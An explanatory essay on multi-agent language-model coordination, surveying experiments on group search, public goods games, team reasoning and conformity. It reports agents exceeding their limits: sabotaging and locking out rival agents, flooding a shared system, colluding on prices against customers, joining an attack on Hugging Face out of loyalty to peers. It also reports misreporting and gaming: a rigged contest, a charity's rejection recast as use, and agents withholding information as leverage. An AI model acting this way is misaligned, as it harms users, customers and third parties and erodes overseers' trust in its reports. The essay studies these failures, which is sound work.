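Searching for flaws in software should suit a group, because many agents can look in different places and one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported giving 45 agents the same instructions to search 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all could use a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared the group with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

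The coordinating agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. Some of the coordinating agents built tools for the search and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

However, Anthropic told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could search wherever they expected to find flaws most easily. About half of the 266 flaws the coordinating agents found were outside the core directories. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods found roughly the same number per token. The coordinating agents also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so neither method could simply replace the other.

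The freedom to choose where to look may therefore explain much of the difference. To separate its effect from that of coordination, Anthropic would need to let independent agents search the same code with the same number of tokens. A forum where agents can see what others have reported would clearly be useful if the independent agents kept finding the same easy flaws, but it might add little if they spread out by themselves.

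Coordination was harder when the agents' tasks depended on one another. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours, and every group produced a bad one. Agents running on older models often wrote conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Those running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by working in separate files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still combined most of their changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

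### The cost of passing information along

Liu offers a theory of why groups so often do worse than a single agent. Economists such as Ronald Coase explained the existence of firms by the cost of making deals in a market. Liu applies the same reasoning to the information that agents pass to one another, and uses the term "contextual transaction cost" for what it takes to keep that information usable. This includes the tokens and time that messages take, the number of handoffs, the details that summaries leave out, gradual changes of meaning, and the work of checking and oversight. In the clinic's dosing sheet, contextual transaction costs include both the loss of the words "per kilogram" between the manufacturer's document and the worker's report and the second reading that might have caught the mistake.

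On this theory, a group is worthwhile only if its gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed these costs, the extra computation and the added risk. Liu combines them in a measure of efficiency,

CE = (Q × P) / (1 + λ × Cost)

where Q is the quality of the work, P is the chance of success, and λ sets how heavily cost counts.

Liu then simulated 8,000 tasks. Each task is a set of seven ratings for properties such as complexity, ambiguity and how easily the work divides. Formulas turn these ratings into a result for each of seven ways of organising the work. An "adaptive" form, which changes its structure to suit the task, did best, followed by a group with a shared store of notes. A manager with subordinates, a pipeline of specialists and a debating committee all did worse than a single agent.

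Liu also ran real language models on a few tasks in software repair, document reading, legal review and literature synthesis. Each form had 12 runs with commercial models and 8 with open-source ones. The efficiency scores below are comparable only within a column.

| Form | Simulation | Real runs, commercial models | Real runs, open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 12.8 | 81.4 | 41.0 |
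| Pipeline | 8.5 | 39.9 | 29.1 |
| Shared store | 20.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive | 24.2 | 53.6 | 32.4 |

In the simulation, the adaptive form was the most efficient on 69 percent of tasks and the single agent on fewer than 5 percent. In the real runs, the single agent came first with both sets of models.

The simulation's assumptions largely produce its ranking. Liu defines the adaptive form as one that examines a task and picks a suitable structure at low cost, so it is not surprising that it ranks first. Liu checked the result by letting a learning program choose among the forms, and the program also tended to choose the adaptive one. But the program learned from the same formulas, so its choice is not independent evidence. The link between cost and efficiency is also partly arithmetic, because cost is in the denominator of the efficiency measure. Liu describes in words how each property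 of a task affects the result but does not give the weights, so it is hard to tell whether other reasonable weights would reverse the ranking.

In the simulation, the debating committee's average quality was 1.7, compared with 43.8 for a single agent. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments with real models, groups of debating agents did about 75 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis. Debate may often be wasteful, but the simulation probably penalizes it too heavily.

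The real runs are better evidence, though which setup looks better depends on how much weight cost is given. With commercial models, the shared store scored slightly higher on quality than the single agent (94.1 compared with 92.0), and both succeeded every time. The single agent scored far higher on efficiency because the cost term divides its score by about 1.1 and the shared store's by about 2.1. A clinic that wants the safest possible dosing sheet might accept the higher cost for two extra points of quality, but a difference that small over 12 runs could be due to chance. The tasks were also easy for these models, so by Kim and colleagues' threshold a group had little room to help.

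### Whether any test varied a social support

These experiments varied the models, the connections between agents, the structure of the group and where agents could search. None compared otherwise identical groups with and without shared motivation, shared identity or moral accountability. Liu's simulation therefore cannot show that committees and hierarchies of agents fail because they lack these features of human groups. The failures on MoltBook and in Minecraft cannot show this either. Motivated agents might have answered more questions on MoltBook, but even devoted colleagues would waste effort if they split a three-step job among three people.

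We can learn somewhat more from the successes. Kim and colleagues gave groups of agents a goal, a division of labour and a way to exchange findings, and the groups beat a single agent at financial analysis. If the agents had no concern for a common goal and no sense of being a "we", then this task did not require either. This conclusion assumes that the agents lacked both, which Kim and colleagues had no reason to test.

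Some of Anthropic's experiments varied what agents were told about their group. In the game-building test, one set of instructions simply asked the agents to form teams, another prescribed the kinds of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference. However, these instructions imitated the outward form of a human organisation, and there is no reason to think that calling an agent the chief executive makes the others loyal to it.

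Changing the model made a much larger difference in another of Anthropic's tests, in which each of four agents held facts that the others lacked. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Mythos 5 might be better at recognising which facts matter, or its training might have made it more willing to speak up against an apparent consensus. Because the models differ in many ways at once, the test cannot show how much of the gap is due to ability and how much to anything resembling concern for the group's decision.

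*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in groups where agents lost nothing by sharing information and were all instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Automating one side of the communication helped distinguish agents that failed to cooperate from agents that did not know how. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had been withholding. Assigning a common goal was therefore not enough to make these agents cooperate. The rewards could work without creating shared motivation, because an agent rewarded for sharing has a reason to share whether or not it cares about the group's revenue.

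## What shared motivation does and what can replace it

A reward for sharing information works by aligning the member's interests with the group's. These interests constantly diverge in human groups, where one person makes the effort and everyone enjoys the result, so each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. Shared motivation also aligns them, because a member who cares about the common goal has a reason to work even if most of the benefit goes to her colleagues.

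### Why people hold back in groups

Economists study the problem with the public goods game. Each of N players starts with e tokens, and player i puts cᵢ of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m, which is greater than 1 but less than N, and divides it equally. Player i ends up with

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + m(c₁ + … + c_N)/N

Suppose four people have 20 tokens each and m is 1.6. If they all contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each gets 24. The fourth player, the free rider, also keeps her 20 and ends up with 44. Each token a player contributes returns only 0.4 to her, whatever the others do, so four players who care only about their own payoffs contribute nothing and finish with 20 each instead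 of 32.

Concern for the others can make contributing worthwhile. If a player values a token in someone else's hands at w times a token in her own, she gains by contributing one when 0.4 + 1.2w exceeds 1, that is, when w is above 0.5. As the group grows with the same multiplier, a selfish member's return on a token falls towards zero, but the threshold for w never rises above 0.625. Moderate concern can therefore sustain effort in groups where self-interest cannot.

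Experiments confirm that people do less in groups, partly because they coordinate poorly and partly because they try less hard. In a study published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that men pulling in groups of eight exerted about half as much force per person as men pulling alone. Some of that loss came from poor timing. In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins isolated the loss of effort by asking people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. People who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them made about 74 percent as much noise as they did alone. Nobody else was shouting, so poor coordination could not explain the drop. Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing.

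Steven Karau and Williams combined 78 studies in 1993 and found a moderate tendency for people to put in less effort in groups than alone. People loafed less when the task meant something to them or they valued the group, as one would expect if shared motivation matters. They also loafed less when someone could evaluate each person's contribution, which suggests that even among humans, being able to see who did what can partly replace shared motivation.

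### One payoff or several

Some groups have no free-rider problem. In the theory of teams that the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published in 1972, all members have the same payoff and differ only in what they know. Suppose one worker agent in the clinic's group knows which of two tablet strengths the clinic stocks, and the other has to write down how many tablets to give. A correct sheet earns the group 10 points and an incorrect one earns nothing. If the second worker guesses, the expected score is 5. If the first sends a message, the group loses 1 point but the sheet is correct, which leaves 9. If both workers have the group's payoff as their own, the first will send the message, and the only remaining problem is to work out which messages gain the group more points than they use.

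Now suppose the first worker loses 1 point by sending the message and receives only a tenth of the benefit. The message still brings the group 5 points, more than the 1 point lost, but it brings the sender only 0.5. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds on Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of this situation. Suppose an action takes c from the member who performs it, adds Δ to the group's output and gives that member a share s of the addition. The group as a whole gains whenever Δ > c, but a self-interested member refuses to act whenever sΔ < c.

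Agents given the same objective are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense only if they choose as members of such a team would, and the models that withheld information in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* did not. When a program made all the requests, so that the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 99 percent of the maximum possible number of tasks, while groups running on o3 completed 15 percent. When the program answered the requests instead, the o3 groups reached 95 percent, so o3 clearly knew how to make requests and submit finished tasks.

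In its private notes, o3 often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip, although nothing in the experiment called for bargaining. Rewarding it with a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it shared nearly tripled its output. Under the same instruction, another model's agents had worked as a team, while o3's agents acted more like traders in a market.

Those models date from 2025. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them much newer, and scored each only on tasks it could solve alone. Some tasks included necessary work that was assigned to no one. In one, a supplier announced that prices would rise on Monday, when an absent colleague's order for £18,640 was due to go out. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four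 times but protected only its own orders from the increase.

Opus would probably have helped if it had looked. In a closer study of six models, the agents had never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures, and they acted in 73 of the 76 runs where they did notice it. This fits team theory well, since the agents lacked information. A loafing human colleague would more often see the need and hope that somebody else would deal with it.

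Team theory fits much less well when a teammate is difficult. In other tasks, the model had to divide supplies with a teammate and find the split with the highest combined value. The leading models found it every time when they worked alone with all the facts, 84 percent of the time with an ordinary teammate, and only 14 percent of the time with a teammate who used guilt and threatened to walk away. With the difficult teammate, they nearly always asked what the teammate needed but then accepted a worse split. These deals still reached 95 percent of the best joint score on average, but the agents had the common objective and the relevant information, and gave up the objective to avoid a quarrel.

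### Whether agents care about their goals

People disagree about whether AI agents have motivations at all, and so about whether they can share one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having one. In this sense, a chess program wants to protect its queen, and agents that steadily pursue an assigned objective want to achieve it. If they all pursue the same objective, they have a common goal, and on this view little question remains about whether they share a motivation.

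Others think that a goal has to matter to whoever has it. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn, and *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) states that AI lacks "intentionality, care, and responsibility". The case for this view is that nothing goes well or badly for a chess program, even when it loses, and that its goal is only the one its designers gave it. The point about designers is weak, because people also get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing. The point about losing is harder to answer, but it concerns what a system experiences, if anything, and experiments on behaviour cannot settle that.

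Experiments can show whether agents act as if they cared about the group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a combined 120. If they fell short, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had kept. When the risk of catastrophe was zero, contributing helped nobody, so an agent that cared about the group would have had no reason to do it. Yet four of the five models still gave between 18 and 37 units per player, about as much as when the risk was real. A habit of contributing an equal share is a likelier explanation for most of these models, though Huynh and colleagues leave the cause open. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk to 0.3 units, but Grok 4.20 still gave almost everything.

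Malenfant's experiment suggests the opposite for some models. An agent could take a sure reward or pay to uncover a hazard in another agent's case. Given the size of the rewards, paying was in the agent's own interest only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the price. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never helping just below the threshold and always helping just above it. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 percent of the decisions where it stood to lose by helping, although it could correctly identify which choice paid more. In its written reasons, it sometimes accepted the loss to keep the other agent from an unsafe choice.

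That is how a colleague who cared would behave. But in a fuller version of the game, where the agents also had to pass on warnings and act on them, Fable uncovered hazards 56 percent of the time when the game deducted nothing for doing so and 6 percent when it deducted 0.15. An operator could not count on Fable to help, whether or not anything matters to it.

### Free riding and low effort among agents

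Some language models do free-ride in public goods games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens a round and the same multiplier of 1.6. In each round, the agents chose whether to play in a setting where members could punish or reward one another. The instructions suggested no goal. Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the study was based on. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4.

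Reasoning no longer seems to separate the models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models in games played only once, including a three-player public goods game. All six put their own payoff first, with or without extended reasoning, and they often justified their choices by self-interest. This is evidence against expecting agents to contribute spontaneously, but it is weak evidence about groups with an assigned common objective. In the four-player game, an agent that maximised the group's total would contribute everything, because each token contributed adds 0.6 to that total.

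Reports of laziness among agents that do share a reward are therefore more relevant. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carried out the steps. Training rewarded both agents only for the final answer. The second agent increasingly left its turns blank or copied the planner, and the pair's score fell from 75.0 percent before training to 74.4 percent after.

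The training method's arithmetic caused at least part of this apparent loafing. It divided the credit for each exchange by its number of turns, so each turn of a two-turn success counted twice as much as each turn of a four-turn success. Exchanges in which one agent did almost nothing tended to be short, so training reinforced them. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues also credited each step according to how much it influenced the next, which resembles Karau and Williams's finding that people work harder when others can identify their contributions.

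Other apparent cases have little to do with effort. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that as groups of small models grew, each extra agent added less, much as each extra man did on Ringelmann's rope. On free-form mathematics problems, thirty agents that read one another's answers gave about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents, while thirty that each reconsidered only their own answer gave about as much as six. The agents in the first group were copying one another, and more effort would not have made their answers more varied.

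Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use "cognitive loafing" to describe how models responded when told that other AI reviewers had agreed on a false answer. With two reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100 to 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the false answer. In one condition, 68 percent of the reasoning was valid but only 23 percent of the final answers were correct. An agent that works out the right answer but reports the wrong one has conformed to the group despite making the effort.

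An AI agent does not get tired or bored, so it has no obvious reason of its own to save effort. It may still hold back effort because its training rewarded brevity, because its instructions give it a separate payoff, or because it picked up a habit of bargaining from human text. An operator can change the training and the instructions directly, which is an advantage over managing people.

### Making self-interest serve the group

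If agents have separate payoffs, an operator can also change the rules so that each agent gains by helping. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this without making the agents less selfish. One is a contract, in which the players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. In the four-player game, a player gains 0.6 for each token she withholds. If she had to pay the others 0.7 for each one, a player who withheld all her tokens would end up with 44 − 14 = 30, less than the 32 she would get by contributing.

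Another method lets players delegate their decision to a third party, called a mediator. The mediator announces its plan beforehand. For example, it might contribute for everyone if all players delegate and contribute nothing otherwise. No player then has to fear being the only contributor. Contracts and mediators worked best. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also encouraged cooperation, but the effect weakened sharply when partners changed.

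Shared motivation has one advantage over these methods, which is that it can lead to useful actions nobody specified in advance. Whoever wrote the contract had to know that contributions were what mattered and be able to count them. A nurse who cares about patients will report a confusing label even if no agreement mentions labels.

### Where an assigned objective fails

An assigned objective can largely replace shared motivation when it covers everything that matters, every agent has the same one, and the agents act on it. The groups that beat a single agent at financial analysis roughly met these conditions. When the conditions aren't met, the agents' lack of concern for a common goal becomes noticeable.

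Agents often get their instructions from different people, and those instructions can conflict. In one of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026, three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

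Anthropic ran this 120 times per model and counted a truce when all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then relented. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the run did not finish within the four hours. Greater capability didn't produce restraint by itself, since Mythos-class models often forced the others out before negotiating.

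In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to decide, as a sensible employee would. In several runs, however, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned what their users had asked for. This ended the conflict, but nobody had established which language the software's owners needed.

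An objective can also leave out harm to others. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each extra request slightly improved one agent's chances and slowed the system for everyone, which is the public goods game in reverse. A limit on requests would probably have prevented this without making any agent more considerate.

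Limits and contracts are harder to design when cooperation is the problem. Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. If buyers choose the cheapest seller, competition should push prices down towards the wholesale cost. But agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one watched a public price list and matched each other's prices to the penny. They could cooperate against their customers without any loyalty to one another because each made more money that way.

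More fellow feeling among agents would not necessarily help outsiders either. Wu and colleagues quote METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly from "a general inclination to help their 'peers'", although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Operators usually want agents to care about the purpose of the work, which is different from caring about the other agents doing it.

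Instructions rarely state that purpose in full. In Anthropic's example, a woman asks an agent to buy her new shoes without saying that they should fit or that she has other uses for her money. An agent that takes the request literally may satisfy it and still leave her worse off. In a group, each agent may receive only a fragment of the request, which makes the purpose even harder to infer.

On long projects, agents also need to notice when their goal has drifted. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where up to 27 agents work towards a shared goal for weeks at a time. When they raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they spent more effort on proving that the donation links were genuine than on reaching donors. In a project to reduce global poverty, they built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and a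 charity politely turned it down. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end they were telling others that the charity used it to check more than 100 million people.

The Village is an informal observation without a comparison group, and human committees also lose sight of their aims. But a person who cares about poverty has a reason to stop and ask whether the work is helping the poor. An operator can assign that question to one of the agents, or to a human who reviews the goal at fixed intervals. Otherwise it becomes a need that is nobody's job, and Wu and colleagues' agents often failed to notice such needs.

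## What shared identity does and what can replace it

Shared motivation gives people a common goal, but they can still fail to achieve it because the goal doesn't determine what each person should do. For example, two friends who lose each other in a crowd both want to meet, but each has to guess where the other will go. Shared identity may help, because someone who thinks of herself as part of a "we" can ask what the group should do and then do her part.

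Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to. When they have one of these groups in mind, they tend to favour its members and adopt its aims and norms. Very little is needed to trigger this. In experiments published in 1971, Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned them at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group. Even so, when they divided money between two other boys, they tended to give more to the one from their own group.

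### The Hi-Lo game

The theory of team reasoning describes how thinking as a "we" can change a decision. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed it partly to explain a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

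Nearly everyone chooses High, but Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that standard game theory cannot explain why. In that theory, a rational player makes the best reply to what she expects the other to do. If she thinks the other will choose High with probability p, High is worth 2p to her and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better whenever p is above one third. But the other player's choice depends on what he expects from her. If each expects the other to choose Low, Low is the best reply for both. High–High and Low–Low are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by changing her choice alone, and the theory gives no basis for selecting one over the other.

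A player who knows nothing about the other cannot justify choosing High by assuming that the other is equally likely to choose High or Low. On that assumption, High is worth 1 and Low only 0.5, so the player should choose High. But if this argument were sound, the other player could follow it too and would certainly choose High, which contradicts the assumption.

In Hi-Lo, even two perfect altruists have no more reason to expect High from each other than two egoists do. The players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so if each player values a weighted average of the two, the outcomes are still worth 2, 1 or 0 to her and the game stays the same. In the public goods game, by contrast, enough concern for the others made contributing worthwhile.

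Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out reasoning that does select High. A player starts from the premise that she belongs to a group whose members each identify with it, meaning that they think of it as a single unit with a single objective. All the members know, and know that the others know, that each of them identifies with the group, that each wants its payoff to be as high as possible, and that only High–High achieves this. She concludes that she should choose High, her part of that combination. Asking "What should I do?" gives her no settled answer in Hi-Lo because the answer depends on the other player, but when she asks "What should we do?" she can compare all four combinations and see that High–High is clearly best.

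Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when others may not be reasoning in the same way. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. On Bacharach's theory, a player who adds up the pair's payoffs cooperates even if she is certain that the other will defect, because the pair then gets 5 in total rather than 2. On Sugden's theory, she cooperates only if she has assurance that the other player will too. A group of Bacharach's players would be more likely to keep cooperating when they were unsure what others would do, but a single selfish member could exploit them.

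Some theorists doubt that team reasoning is more than a change in what players care about. Duijf argues that it can count as a particular kind of change in the players' payoffs, whereas Gold and Colman hold that the players must also come to see the group as the one deciding. Choosing High does not prove that a player is team reasoning, because a player who assumes that the other picks at random will also choose High, as will one who expects to meet such a player. Games in which every matching choice has the same payoff provide better evidence. In these games, *Testing team reasoning* (2022) found that coordination is related to how strongly people identify with their group.

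### Copies of one program

Agents can have an identity in several senses. An agent may have a role, such as reviewer, or an invented personality. Several agents may run on the same model. Agents may also identify with a group in Gold and Sugden's sense, which involves thinking of the group as a unit. A role distinguishes an agent from others in the group and a shared model makes it similar to them, but neither requires it to think of the group this way.

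The clinic's two workers could face a Hi-Lo game. If both report doses per kilogram of body weight, the planner can merge their tables into a sheet that suits every patient. If both report doses for an average adult, the tables still fit together but are less useful. If they use different units, the tables don't fit together at all. Suppose the workers are copies of a program that chooses the better unit with probability q, and each copy chooses independently. With the payoffs above, each gets an average of

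2q² + (1 − q)²

which is 1.63 when q is 0.9. Neither copy has to think about the other. A habit of picking the option with the larger number is enough, provided both have it.

A copy might also reason that the other copy will choose whatever it chooses, so High brings 2 and Low brings 1. Gold and Colman note that most decision theorists reject this reasoning for people, because a player's choice is only evidence of what someone similar will do and does not cause it. The evidence is much stronger between copies, since one program produces both choices, though neither choice causes the other. A copy that reasons this way is still only predicting the other player, and can do so for purely selfish reasons.

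Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested pairs of copies of the same language model in seven kinds of two-player game. Each copy knew that the other ran on the same model and had instructions to maximise its own reward. The pairs could not communicate and played only once. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of game. Two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt. This game is similar to Hi-Lo but riskier, because a player who chooses the cooperative option alone gets nothing, while the other option is safe.

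Copies can therefore reach good joint outcomes even when their instructions don't mention a "we". It is less clear whether knowing they were copies helped, because Sinishaw and colleagues told every model about its counterpart and so had no comparison with models that weren't told.

The same likeness is a handicap when players have to make different choices. If two copies independently choose the left option with probability q, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. In such games, several of the small models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to pick the same option. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, so the problem is avoidable. Labeling the players can solve it, for instance with a rule that player 1 goes left and player 2 goes right.

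In games between teams of two or three agents, most of the small models did worse than the equilibrium once each agent had three options. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two strongest models on these games because of the cost.

An operator can often avoid such problems by doing the team reasoning for the agents. The clinic can work out which combination of choices is best and write each worker's part into that worker's instructions. Human organisations do this too, but they also rely on members to work out their own parts in situations nobody foresaw.

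### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which agents need to make different guesses. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten always guessed the same number, they would overshoot and undershoot together and could reach only totals divisible by ten.

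Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, an age, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third kept the personas and told each agent to think about what the others might do and how its own actions might affect the result.

Besides success, Riedl measured "synergy", which is information about a group's future that its members' current guesses provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights if the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict whether the lamp will light, but seeing both is enough to know. In the guessing game, two agents have synergy if their guesses together help predict what the pair will do next in a way that neither guess does alone. Such a pattern in the guesses need not be useful or deliberate.

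Groups showed some synergy under all three prompts. On one of the tests, however, only about 3.5 percent of groups passed individually, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance, so that result depends on pooling hundreds of groups. The personas made the agents differ in stable ways, and the instruction to consider the others sharpened these differences. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted how far off the group's next total would be only when the agents had that instruction.

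But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents' guesses have in common) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. In further tests with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, Riedl reports higher success rates with the personas than without them. So personas can change how agents coordinate, but whether this improves the result seems to depend on the model.

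These personas gave each agent an individual identity and no reason to think of the ten as a group. An operator who wanted only to win the game could create the differences more simply, by telling nine agents to repeat their first guess and the tenth to adjust its guess. If the tenth could choose from a wide enough range, it could search for the target alone.

### When agents are too alike

Without such roles, agents on the same model can make the same choice even when they have many alternatives. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate branches of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, each agent in a group was told to create something impressive, and more than half built either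 a program that renders images by tracing light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

Duplicate titles are harmless, but when the agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their joint reward. Correlated errors make a group's vote less informative, and correlated actions can exhaust a resource or break an agreement all at once. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

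Interaction can produce further uniformity. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which two randomly chosen agents meet and each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and aims only to score points for itself. For the larger groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate thousands of agents.

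Nearly all the groups ended up using a single word, although no agent was aiming for this. Some groups amplified a preference their members already had, some developed a preference their members did not have individually, and some settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. In one case with GPT-4o, the share of runs ending on the favoured word rose from 60 percent with 3 agents to 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and nearly 100 percent with 1,000. With Llama 3.1 and another pair of words, groups of six or more reversed the preference of the individual agents. A developer who tests one agent, or even a group of five, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a larger group.

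### Following the majority

In Flint and colleagues' simulations, agents learned about the group only through their own encounters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups in which an agent sees what all the others have chosen. The agents start with one of two arbitrary options, and one agent at a time chooses again. They have no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to do so. Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning the share of agents who hold it minus the share who hold the other. The chance that an agent picks the first option is then

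P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent.

If all the agents chose again at a lead of m, the new lead would on average be tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. With a β of 1.5, a lead of 0.2 tends to become 0.29 and keeps growing until most of the group agrees. With a β of 0.8, the same lead tends to shrink to 0.16 and eventually disappears. Agreement therefore requires a β above 1. The majority force weakens as a group grows, so there may be a maximum group size at which agents running on a given model can agree. According to ScienceAlert, describing the version published in *Science Advances*, the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while groups of 1,000 running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed. Those models are now old,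 and more capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) puts Llama's limit at about 50 agents and attributes it to perception. An agent recognises a strong majority in a group of any size but has trouble detecting a weak one in a large group. If that is right, the limit has little to do with social bonds, and a program that counted the choices for the agents might remove it.

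Conformity can also keep a group on the side that its members do not favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a term h for the agents' own bias:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks the option it favours 60 percent of the time. But when 95 percent of the group hold the other option, the agent picks the majority's option 96 percent of the time, so the majority persists.

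De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of Gemini agents could get stuck in this way on about 60 percent of the pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents on about 30 percent. In one test with Gemma 3 27B, the researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their stated opinion. The group changed sides and did not change back after the researchers removed the 35. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, however, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong.

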